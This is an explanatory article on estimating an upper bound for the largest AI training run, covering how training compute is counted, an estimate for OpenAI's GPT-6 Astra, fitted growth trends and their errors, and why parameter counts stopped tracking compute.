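# Estimating an upper bound on the largest AI training run from past trends

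## What does it mean to bound the largest training run?

A training run turns a body of data into a working AI model. The model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During the run, a cluster of computers repeatedly passes data through the model, changing the parameters slightly each time so that the outputs come closer to the right ones. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the run's training compute, and the largest run up to a given date is the one with the most training compute. Estimating an upper bound means using past runs, and the money and machines behind them, to work out how much training compute the largest run could use by some later date.

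The size of the largest training run matters to forecasters because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. It also matters to regulators, whose rules can depend on how much compute a model used. Rahman, Owen and You (2024) note in *Tracking large-scale AI models* that the EU AI Act and the US executive order then in force both set reporting requirements by compute threshold.

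Training runs are measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers stored with a movable decimal point. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip performs it. Many writers use "FLOPS" for both, so it is worth checking which one they mean. The amounts are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP and its GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25, a gap of almost four orders of magnitude.

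The size of a run also depends on what is counted. *Estimation*, part of the manual of Epoch AI, the nonprofit whose figures most of this field relies on, includes pretraining (the long first phase on general data) and any pretrained model that the developer built upon. It lists later finetuning in a separate column and excludes experiments and abandoned attempts. Excluding experiments can greatly affect comparisons between models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 when experiments are included. The example also shows why "largest up to a date" and "largest within a year" are different quantities. A company can train a smaller model than its last one, so the yearly maximum can fall, while the all-time record can only stay the same or rise.

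### Two ways to count the operations

For a standard language model, the easier method needs two numbers, the parameter count and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes 2, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, in which the computer works out how to change each parameter, takes about twice as many, which adds 4. If the developer goes through the data several times, the token count includes every pass. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on any given token, the formula includes only the active ones. OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

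The other method starts from the machines:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' advertised peak speed that a run achieves. Chips fall short of that peak because they spend time waiting for memory and for each other, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. Its worked example is OpenAI's ImageGPT, which took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. A V100 has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so at 30% utilisation the total comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design when it can, because utilisation is often a guess.

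When a developer discloses too little for either method, researchers estimate compute from benchmark scores. They fit a curve to the scores of models with known compute, then use it to estimate how much compute a model with a given score probably needed. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while the true value was 1.0 × 10^24. Epoch does not use the method for "reasoning" models, because they spend extra compute when answering and so score higher than their training compute would suggest.

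### How large was GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and described it as its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). According to Artificial Analysis, the company has not disclosed the parameter count, so the first formula cannot be used, but the second can be used with care.

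Even a chip count can be misread. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes a post by Nvidia's chief executive about "~100K+" of the company's Grace Blackwell NVLink72 systems and takes these to be server racks. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so on that reading OpenAI would have used over seven million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, referred that same week to "more than 100,000 GPUs", which is surely what Huang meant too.

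Nvidia rates a Grace Blackwell GPU at about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training. For the duration there is only Infobae, which gives 90 to 120 days without saying where the range comes from. The short run at low utilisation, then the long run at high utilisation:

100,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 90 days ≈ 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP

100,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.5 × 120 days ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

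At 40% utilisation the cluster performs 10^20 operations every second and passes 10^27 after 116 days.

The New York Times gave a similar figure. Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101*, reports that the newspaper's October 2026 feature on the arithmetic that data centres perform put Astra at nearly an octillion operations, or just under 10^27. This agreement adds little support, because the newspaper's numbers rest on Epoch AI's estimates, according to Parekh, and an estimator outside OpenAI has little to go on beyond the same public chip count. Infobae's cost range of $500 million to $1 billion adds little either, since it is the same 90 to 120 days multiplied by an hourly rental price.

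An estimate made before Astra provides a better independent check on the scale. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs, with Nvidia's older H100 as the mainline chip. One Grace Blackwell GPU has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, so Astra's cluster is equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. One would therefore expect it to support a run close to 10^27 FLOP.

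The figure could be higher if training lasted longer or used a lower-precision number format. *GPT 6*, a chronology of statements about the model, quotes OpenAI's chief executive on 12 March 2026 saying that the company was "training right now" in Abilene, Texas. The model in training was probably Astra, which was released nearly six months later. Six months of training at 40% would make about 1.6 × 10^27. If OpenAI did much of the work in an 8-bit format, the peak speed would double. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so the top of the range would rise to 2.6 × 10^27. The figure could also be lower, because reinforcement learning, the later phase in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results, tends to keep chips much less busy than pretraining does. About 9 × 10^26 is a reasonable central figure, but nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the run exceeded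 10^27.

### The list of past runs and its holes

Nearly all the estimates of this kind that forecasters use come from one place, Epoch AI's notable models dataset. To get into the wider database a model must have reliable documentation, must learn, and must actually have gone through training. It then counts as notable, under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, if it meets any one of several tests:

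- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far if that is greater
- over a million monthly users
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark
- historical importance, or similar standing in the judgement of Epoch's staff

The citation threshold used to be 1,000, and Epoch AI's overview page still lists that number. The change hardly affects the largest runs, because they qualify on cost anyway.

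Models that are missing from the list, or listed without a compute figure, do matter. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months. Secrecy is harder to deal with than delay. When Rahman and colleagues counted models above 10^23 FLOP in April 2024, they confirmed 81 and found another 86 that might qualify but whose developers had not published enough to tell. They also allowed that laboratories may train large models and never announce them. Epoch AI's later list of models above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries, and 8 of them, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no compute figure. Only 9 are labelled "high-precision". Data on training duration are scarcer still. For a study of language models that ranked among the five largest at release, Epoch AI had durations for 38 models since 2020.

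Companies occasionally disclose some information about a training run. In March 2025 Anthropic told a writer, in a note that Willison (2025) reposted, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. From information like this, Epoch AI estimated that the model used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. That range spans almost a factor of ten, even though Anthropic had been forthcoming by industry standards.

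These gaps are worst for the largest runs, the ones an estimate of the maximum most needs data on, because the companies that train them have the most reason to keep quiet. The table lists the main record-setting runs since 2020, leaving out several short-lived records between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Quality of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
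| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | Good: published parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Weak: second-hand reports of hardware and duration |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Weak: some hardware details, plus benchmark scores |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | "High-precision" according to Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | Uncertain: often vague company statements |
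| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | about 9 × 10^26 | Uncertain: public chip count, unsourced duration |

Epoch AI attaches a 90% interval to each confidence label in its database: a factor of 3 either way for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". Its manual uses GPT-4 as the example of a speculative estimate. But according to leaked data cited by Transformer, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 peaks at 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP implies a utilisation of about 33%, which is quite ordinary. If the leak is right, the estimate is unlikely to be off by anything close to a factor of 31.

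The same check gives less support to the estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used 246 million H100-hours to train it. At 30–50% of the H100's 16-bit peak, that makes 2.6 to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Reaching 5 × 10^26 would take 57% of that peak, or some work in 8-bit. So the step in compute from Grok 4 to Astra might be less than a doubling or more than a tripling.

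On the public evidence, Astra is the best candidate for the largest known training run. Epoch AI's summary of its findings still named Grok 4 in September 2026, and its *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November, names no record-holder. No reliable public figure exists for the training compute of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and a developer could have done a larger run without announcing it.

### Four things people call a bound

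Writers use "upper bound" for at least four different quantities, whose values for the same date can differ by a factor of ten or more.

A hard ceiling is a value that the largest run cannot pass, given some limit on chips, money, power or time. Josh You estimated for Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of the year in which he spoke. If all of them were H100s running at full advertised speed for a whole year, they would perform about 1.6 × 10^28 operations, and no single run on that stock in that year could exceed this. The claim is safe but nearly useless, because the ceiling is some 250 times the estimate for GPT-4.5. OpenAI needed most of those chips to serve customers and run experiments, and Josh You thought that using even half of its GPUs on one run for three months would be "pretty irresponsible". The ceiling also rises as soon as the company buys more chips.

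Someone drafting a law usually wants to know how many models it will cover, meaning how many training runs will be above a threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts this number from the notable models dataset by projecting how each year's releases will be distributed by compute, then counting those above each threshold. Epoch AI has made a similar projection of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Such a count gives little information about how far the largest run will be above the threshold.

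There is, however, an exact link between counts and maxima: the largest run is below some value b precisely when the number of runs above b is zero. Suppose runs above b arrive independently of one another, and a forecaster expects 0.05 of them on average by the end of 2028. The chance of none is then e^(−0.05), about 95%, which makes b the 95th percentile of the maximum. Such a high percentile is what most people need from a bound. It answers how large a run to prepare for if one accepts being wrong, say, one time in twenty. (Rival companies watch each other closely, so the independence is doubtful.)

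One can also fix a compute value and estimate the probability that the largest run reaches it. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether a model of at least 10^27 FLOP will appear before 1 June 2027. A forecaster who answers 10% puts the 90th percentile of the largest run at 10^27 FLOP. The rules give priority to developers' statements, then to Epoch AI's estimates, regardless of their confidence label. For Astra, at 40% utilisation, 110 days of training gives 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP and 120 days gives 1.04 × 10^27, so the answer could depend on ten days of training that nobody outside OpenAI can verify.

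The expected next record is the centre of the forecast and the figure a trend line gives most directly. It makes a poor bound because, if the forecast is good, the real record will exceed it about half the time. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues wrote that the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the first to do so was Grok 3, in February 2025. The forecast was close, but a regulator who had treated 10^26 FLOP as a limit would have seen Grok 3 use more than four times that amount within a year.

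## How far does a fitted growth trend take the largest run?

The simplest way to forecast the largest run is to assume that training compute will go on growing as fast as it has so far. Compute has grown by roughly the same factor every year, so forecasters fit a straight line to its logarithm:

log10(training compute) = a + b × date

The number a sets the height of the line, and b is its slope in orders of magnitude a year. Ordinary regression picks the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the data points and the line. With a slope of 0.7, compute grows by a factor of 10^0.7, or about 5, each year. Since the base-10 logarithm of 2 is 0.301, compute doubles every 0.301 / 0.7 = 0.43 years, or 5.2 months.

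Extrapolating a growth trend means multiplying by the same factor each year, so errors in the growth rate compound. Over five years, growth of 4× a year multiplies the size of the largest run by about 1,000, while growth of 5× a year multiplies it by about 3,100.

### The fits since 2018

The first widely read fit was much steeper than today's. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) put the doubling time of the largest runs at 3.4 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Compute had risen 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that Google's DeepMind published in October 2017. OpenAI chose well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and gave enough detail to estimate how much. It expected cost to limit the trend eventually, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon.

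*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) replied two months later that experiments growing at this rate would quickly become unaffordable. The trend had already broken. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) recounts a comparison by Alex Lyzhov in which GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. At the growth rate OpenAI had fitted, it would have used almost 600 times as much.

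Sevilla and colleagues used 123 systems, compared with the 15 OpenAI had fitted, and divided the history into three eras. Until about 2010, compute doubled about every 21 months, close to Moore's law, which says that the density of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. After 2010, it doubled in under six months. In late 2015, beginning with DeepMind's AlphaGo, large companies started training models with 10 to 100 times the compute of other models. Compute for these large-scale models doubled about every 10 months.

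To separate the groups, they calculated how many standard deviations the logarithm of each model's compute was above the average for models published within about two years of it. Models from 2016 onwards with a score, Z, of at least 0.76 counted as large-scale. They chose this threshold to match the large models they had already picked out by eye, but lowering it to 0.54, which enlarged the group from 20 models to 32, only lengthened the doubling time from 10.3 months to 11.6.

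When they fitted their own data over the period OpenAI used, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure. So OpenAI had calculated the trend correctly, but its period ended just after the big companies had begun to spend far more. Fitting a line across that jump means treating a one-time rise in budgets as a permanent rate of growth.

Later in 2022, three of these researchers simulated 10,000 future paths for the largest run. They assumed that the fast growth would slow to the rate of Moore's law at an uncertain date, most probably after about eight years. Their median for 2025 was 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range from 2.1 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. At the start of that year, the record was still Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5.0 × 10^25, which was within the range. In February, Grok 3 set a new record at more than three times the top of the range.

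By May 2024 Epoch AI had compute estimates for 333 notable models since 2010, and it recommended summarizing recent growth as 4–5× a year. As a check, it projected both rates forward from GPT-3. The projections put the largest model at 1–3 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023 and 4–8 × 10^25 by December 2023. GPT-4, at about 2 × 10^25, fell within the first range, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25, fell within the second. Both models were in the data used to estimate the rates, which weakens the check. Using only models from before GPT-3, Epoch AI got 3.2× a year for all notable models and 6.9× for the ten largest, which would have given a much less precise forecast.

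Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of language models that ranked among the five largest at release has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. Its dashboard still showed 5× in November 2026.

### Which models should the line go through?

The same database gives quite different growth rates depending on which models are fitted. These are some of the rates Epoch AI published in 2024, with the growth each would produce over five years.

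| Models in the fit | Period | Growth a year (90% interval) | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1× (3.7–4.6) | 1,200× |
| Top ten at release | 2010–2024 | 5.3× (4.9–5.7) | 4,200× |
| Top ten, leaving out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 2018–2024 | 4.2× (3.6–4.9) | 1,300× |
| Top ten, keeping them | 2018–2024 | 3.3× (2.8–4.1) | 390× |
| All notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5× (7.4–12.2) | 77,000× |
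| Top ten language models | mid-2020 to 2024 | 5.0× (3.1–7.3) | 3,100× |
| OpenAI's flagship GPT models (five) | to 2024 | 10.9× (4.0–62.6) | 150,000× |

The size of the top group hardly affects the slope, which was between 5.15× and 5.44× over 2010–2024 for every group from the top 5 to the top 20. In a later analysis, Epoch AI again found little difference between the top 5, 10 and 15, or between start years from 2017 to 2019.

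The fitted growth rate can depend heavily on the year the fit starts. Language models began with far less training compute than the largest game-playing systems and caught up around 2020, so a fit to language models from 2017 includes catch-up growth that could only happen once. For frontier models in general, growth slowed around 2018. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments could grow quickly because they were small compared with the hardware already available, while runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build.

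Extrapolating from a few flagship models can be misleading, as the GPT series shows. Transformer points out that each GPT model before GPT-5 was roughly 100 times larger than the last, which would have put GPT-5 at 10^27 FLOP. OpenAI only got close to that a year later, with Astra.

It is harder to decide whether to include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI left them out because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data, which is unusual among modern systems. Including them lowers the later slope because they raise the early end of the line. Leaving them out seems right for estimating how fast ordinary frontier models grow. But it is questionable for an upper bound, which should allow for a company with a special reason to spend far above the trend, as these runs, the largest of their day, show can happen.

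A more basic problem with a line through all models is that it estimates the average logarithm of compute at a given date, so about half of all models lie above it and the largest lies far above it. In early 2022, the all-models line in Sevilla and colleagues was at 6 × 10^22 FLOP, while the record was about 17 times higher, at about 10^24. Even a line through the top ten models runs through the middle of that group. One can extrapolate from the current record using the slope of such a line, as Epoch AI did with GPT-3, but this assumes that the record will stay the same distance above the group.

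Sevilla and colleagues advise against fitting the trend to record-setting runs alone because outliers tend to dominate. Records are also not independent observations. Each one must beat every earlier run, so one unusually large run keeps other large models off the list for years. When they removed the two AlphaGo systems, the number of record-setters between 2016 and 2022 rose from seven to nine, presumably because models smaller than AlphaGo Zero now counted as records. With so few points, the 95% interval for the doubling time (AlphaGo included) ran from 2.3 to 19.3 months.

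### How wide should the forecast be?

The interval of 4× to 6× describes uncertainty about the slope. Researchers usually get it by bootstrapping, which means drawing models from the list at random, with repeats, refitting the line perhaps a thousand times, and seeing how much the slope varies. More data make this interval narrower. But a new model will not fall exactly on the line, even if the line is perfectly known, and a prediction interval has to allow for that as well. For a straight-line fit to n models, the variance of a new observation around the forecast is

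s² × [1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²]

Here, s is the typical distance of models from the line, t is the date of the forecast, tᵢ are the dates of the past models and t̄ is their average. The last two terms come from uncertainty about the line's height and slope, and they shrink as more past models are included. The 1 accounts for the new model's own scatter around the line, which more data does not reduce.

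AI models scatter widely around the fitted trend. Epoch AI tested its fits by cross-validation, predicting models held back from the fit. For the ten largest language models, with a bend in the line at 2020, the mean squared error was 0.42. If the errors were measured in orders of magnitude, as the widths of the published slope intervals imply, the typical error was 0.65 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 4.5. A 90% prediction interval would then extend about a factor of 12 either way, before allowing for uncertainty in the slope. For all notable models, the typical error was a factor of about 60.

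These figures apply to one additional run from the group. The largest run is by definition at the top of its group, so a forecast of it should have a higher centre and probably a narrower spread. The regression does not show how much higher or narrower, and estimating that requires extreme value statistics.

Regression on records errs in the other direction and makes the forecast look too certain. The five records from GPT-3 to Grok 4 listed in the previous section give a slope of 4.4× a year, with a 90% interval of 3.9× to 5.0×. On average, they fall within about 25% of the fitted line, though their true values aren't known that precisely. The formula then gives a 90% prediction interval of 1.7 × 10^27 to 6.8 × 10^27 FLOP for a record set in September 2026. The central estimate for Astra, 9 × 10^26, is about half the lower limit. Only the very top of Astra's plausible range, about 2.6 ×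 10^27, falls inside the interval.

### The trend against the records of 2025 and 2026

The same test is possible with the standard rate of 5× a year. GPT-4 came out three and a half years before Astra, and Grok 4 came out a little under fourteen months before it.

From GPT-4: 2.1 × 10^25 × 5^3.47 ≈ 5.6 × 10^27 FLOP

From Grok 4: 5 × 10^26 × 5^1.15 ≈ 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP

Astra's 9 × 10^26 is about a sixth of the first figure and less than a third of the second. Even at 4× a year, the bottom of the slope interval, the two lines reach about 2.6 × 10^27 and 2.5 × 10^27, and only the very top of Astra's range is that high.

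Of the older fits extrapolated to September 2026 in the same way, some were too high and others too low. Each row of the table starts from a training run that was a record at the time.

| Fit | Starting point | Result for September 2026 (FLOP) | Relative to Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018: doubling in 3.4 months | AlphaGo Zero | 5.5 × 10^32 | 600,000 times too high |
| Top ten before GPT-3: 6.9× a year | GPT-3 | 5.6 × 10^28 | 60 times too high |
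| All notable models before GPT-3: 3.2× a year | GPT-3 | 4.5 × 10^26 | half |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale models: doubling in 9.9 months | about 10^24 in early 2022 | 5 × 10^25 | a twentieth |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all models since 2010: doubling in 5.6 months | about 10^24 in early 2022 | 9 × 10^26 | about equal |
| Epoch AI, 2024: 4–5× a year | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2.2–4.1 × 10^27 | 2.5 to 4.5 times too high |

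The 2022 simulations also did well. Interpolating between their medians for 2025 and 2030 gives about 7 × 10^26. But a method's success here is only weak evidence that it is reliable. The fit to large-scale models did far worse than the fit to all models, even though it had seemed the better guide to the maximum because it left out the small models. It was based on 16 models from a few unusually slow years. Gemini 1.0 Ultra reached 5 × 10^25 in December 2023, almost three years earlier than the large-scale fit predicts.

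### Slowdown, secrecy or scatter?

Ordinary scatter can produce gaps of this size. In early February 2025, a trend line growing 5× a year from Gemini 1.0 Ultra had reached 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly seven times the record at the time. Grok 3 then came out at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and closed the gap. The record stays flat between large releases while the line keeps rising, so the gap is widest just before a new record. But the September 2026 comparison falls on the date of a new record, when the gap should be smallest.

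The shortfall developed after February 2025. Grok 3 landed almost exactly on the trend line from GPT-4, whose value that month was 4.7 × 10^26. Over the eighteen months from Grok 3 to Astra, the record only about doubled, which is 1.5× a year. Even the top of Astra's range would imply growth of only 3.1× a year. However, this is a single interval between two uncertain estimates, and the record has recovered from a worse stall before. It rose only 1.5-fold from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3, over more than two and a half years, and then nearly 70-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, in slightly less than three years.

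A company may also have done a larger run whose size isn't public. Sevilla and colleagues listed undisclosed models among the possible causes of the slow growth they found between 2016 and 2022, along with chip shortages and limited budgets. To reach the trend line from Grok 4, a hidden run would need 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take a year on Astra's cluster at 40% utilisation. But larger sites now exist. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, a Memphis site owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. At the same utilisation, the whole site could do such a run in about two months. Secrecy could therefore account for the gap, but there is no evidence that it does.

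A real slowdown seems the most likely explanation for at least part of the gap, mostly because some of the earlier growth came from longer training runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5× a year between 2019 and early 2025, with about 1.6× from more chips and 1.6× from faster ones. Training compute grew faster, partly because developers ran the machines for longer. In *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Epoch AI attributes about a third of the 4.8× yearly growth since 2020 to longer runs, and considers runs much longer than a year unlikely. Removing that third, on a logarithmic scale, leaves growth of just under 3× a year.

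GPT-4 and Astra fit this account well. According to leaked figures for GPT-4 and public ones for Astra, the chip count rose fourfold and peak speed per chip rose eightfold. Total peak speed therefore grew 32-fold in three and a half years, or 2.7× a year, close to what Pilz and colleagues found for supercomputers. Training duration hardly changed and utilisation rose slightly, so training compute grew just under 3× a year. Neither duration is official, so the match could be partly luck.

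Growth in AI chip sales has also slowed. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about 6× a year in 2023 but has grown only 2.5× a year since 2024. The largest run can still grow faster than chip sales if a company devotes a larger share of its chips to one model, but that share cannot keep rising indefinitely.

For a forecast from late 2026, growth of 5× a year looks more like the upper part of the range than the middle, and about 3× deserves at least as much weight. Starting from Astra, growth of 3× a year gives 8 × 10^27 FLOP for September 2028, and 5× gives 2.2 × 10^28. Neither is an upper bound, because both are estimates of the expected record.

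OpenAI's next large run could help decide between them. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive expects the run to use 400,000 GPUs, but gives no start date or duration. With the same chips and training time as Astra, it would use about 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP. The line from Grok 4 passed that value in October 2026. If the model were released in July 2027, the record would have grown 5× a year since Astra but would still be less than a third of the value on the Grok 4 line.

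## Why is model size in parameters harder to extrapolate than training compute?

For years, people described the size of an AI model by its parameter count, which still determines how much memory the model takes up and affects what it costs to run. Around 2020, parameter counts were growing faster than training compute, but extrapolating their 2018–2021 growth to the end of 2026 would overestimate the size of the largest model by a factor of 100,000 or more.

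### The record up to GPT-4

OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in 2018, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. Google's Switch Transformer reached 1.6 trillion in January 2021, and in October Alibaba announced M6-10T, with 10 trillion. Both were sparse models, which use only a small part of their parameters on any one token, and they needed little compute for their size. Alibaba trained M6-10T for ten days on 512 GPUs. Even at 50% utilisation on V100 chips, that is less than 3 × 10^22 FLOP, under a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

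In April 2022 Google published PaLM, a dense model, meaning it uses every parameter on every token. PaLM had 540 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as M6-10T, but took around 100 times as much compute to train.

GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and was the first OpenAI model whose parameter count the company kept secret, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the race for more parameters to the earlier race for faster processor clock speeds, which had hit a dead end. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters and estimates that its successors were much smaller. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100–150 tokens a second for $10 per million output tokens, while the original GPT-4 cost $60. Using a model of how fast and cheaply chips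 can run networks of different sizes, Erdil put GPT-4o at around 200 billion parameters, give or take a factor of two, and guessed 400 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### The gap between 20 and 70 billion

Even while model sizes were rising, they did not follow a single trend. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) collected parameter counts for 238 notable models. Sizes grew by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year until 2018 and by 0.9 from then until 2022. But the later models formed two groups, with almost none between 20 and 70 billion parameters. In separate fits, sizes grew by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year among the 102 models below the gap and showed no growth among the 27 above it. Much of the slope of the combined line came from the sudden appearance of the upper group.

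To test whether chance could explain the gap, they simulated 10,000 histories in which model sizes scattered randomly around one exponential trend. They put the probability of a gap this wide at around 1 in 100,000, which is too small to measure directly with 10,000 simulations. For language models alone, which make up most of the upper group, the probability was 1 in 50.

They considered five explanations:

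- **Special hardware.** Derek Jones, who first noticed the gap, suggested that models beyond about 50 billion parameters needed custom-built computers. But most models on both sides of the gap ran on chips that anyone could rent.
- **Splitting the training.** One server with 8 or 16 GPUs could train a model of up to about 20 billion parameters. Anything larger had to run across several servers, which took a lot of engineering. Having paid for that work, a developer might as well build something much bigger. The threshold is real, but practitioners did not describe it as a major factor in their decisions.
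- **Running the finished model.** A 20-billion-parameter model fits on one GPU and a 40-billion one does not. The research collective EleutherAI gave this as its reason for stopping at 20 billion. Yet Meta released OPT-175B for wide use even though it needed 16 GPUs.
- **Unequal budgets.** Rich companies could afford large models and universities could not. This doesn't explain why the rich companies built nothing in between.
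- **Competition with GPT-3.** GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier language model, so developers who wanted to beat it built at its scale, while others worked on new methods or on languages such as Arabic and Japanese.

Villalobos and colleagues thought the last explanation was the best supported, but they had some doubt because the word-embedding system Word2vec had made a similar jump years earlier without leaving a gap. They expected the gap to close within a couple of years. By early 2022 it had already narrowed from an order of magnitude to about half of one, and in February 2023 Meta's Llama, with 65 billion parameters, fell inside it.

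### Why size stopped following compute

Training compute depends on parameters times tokens, so a developer with a given amount of compute can train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size. Given ten times the compute, they would make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's Gopher, which had taken about the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens.

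The Chinchilla result works out at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had fewer than 2. Spending GPT-3's 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP at the new ratio gives:

parameters = √(3.1 × 10^23 / (6 × 20)) ≈ 51 billion

tokens = 20 × 51 billion ≈ 1 trillion

The better model for the same money is less than a third of the size. Erdil calls the switch to Chinchilla's ratio a one-time effect, which is true of that drop, but the switch also permanently slowed the growth of size with compute. If compute grows 5× a year, size grows about 3.3× a year under Kaplan's rule but only 2.2× under Chinchilla's.

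Mixture-of-experts models further weakened the link between parameter count and training compute. Some of their layers are split into many sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs, but only the active parameters, those used for a given token, count towards compute. According to leaked figures, GPT-4 had about 280 billion active parameters out of 1.8 trillion and trained on 13 trillion tokens. This implies 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate, whereas mistakenly using the total parameter count would give 1.4 × 10^26. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, activates 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters.

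Chinchilla's ratio also ignores the compute used to run a model after training. Running a model requires only the forward pass, which takes a third of the operations per token that training does. Once customers have put more than three times as many tokens through a model as it saw in training, running it has taken more compute than training it. Popular models reach that point quickly, so developers train smaller models on far more data than Chinchilla's ratio recommends. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion, which raised training compute more than sevenfold without increasing the parameter count.

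Developers also use distillation, in which a small model is trained on the outputs of a large one. With these methods and better data, small models matched much larger predecessors. The smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024, according to Scientific American.

Erdil points out that the speed and cost of serving each token matter much more if a reasoning model writes ten tokens of reasoning for every token the user sees. Agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, use even more tokens. On 1 November 2026, Elon Musk wrote that the cost of serving his company's agent had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue", as Teslarati's *Grok Bot users hit with weekly limits early* (2026) reports.

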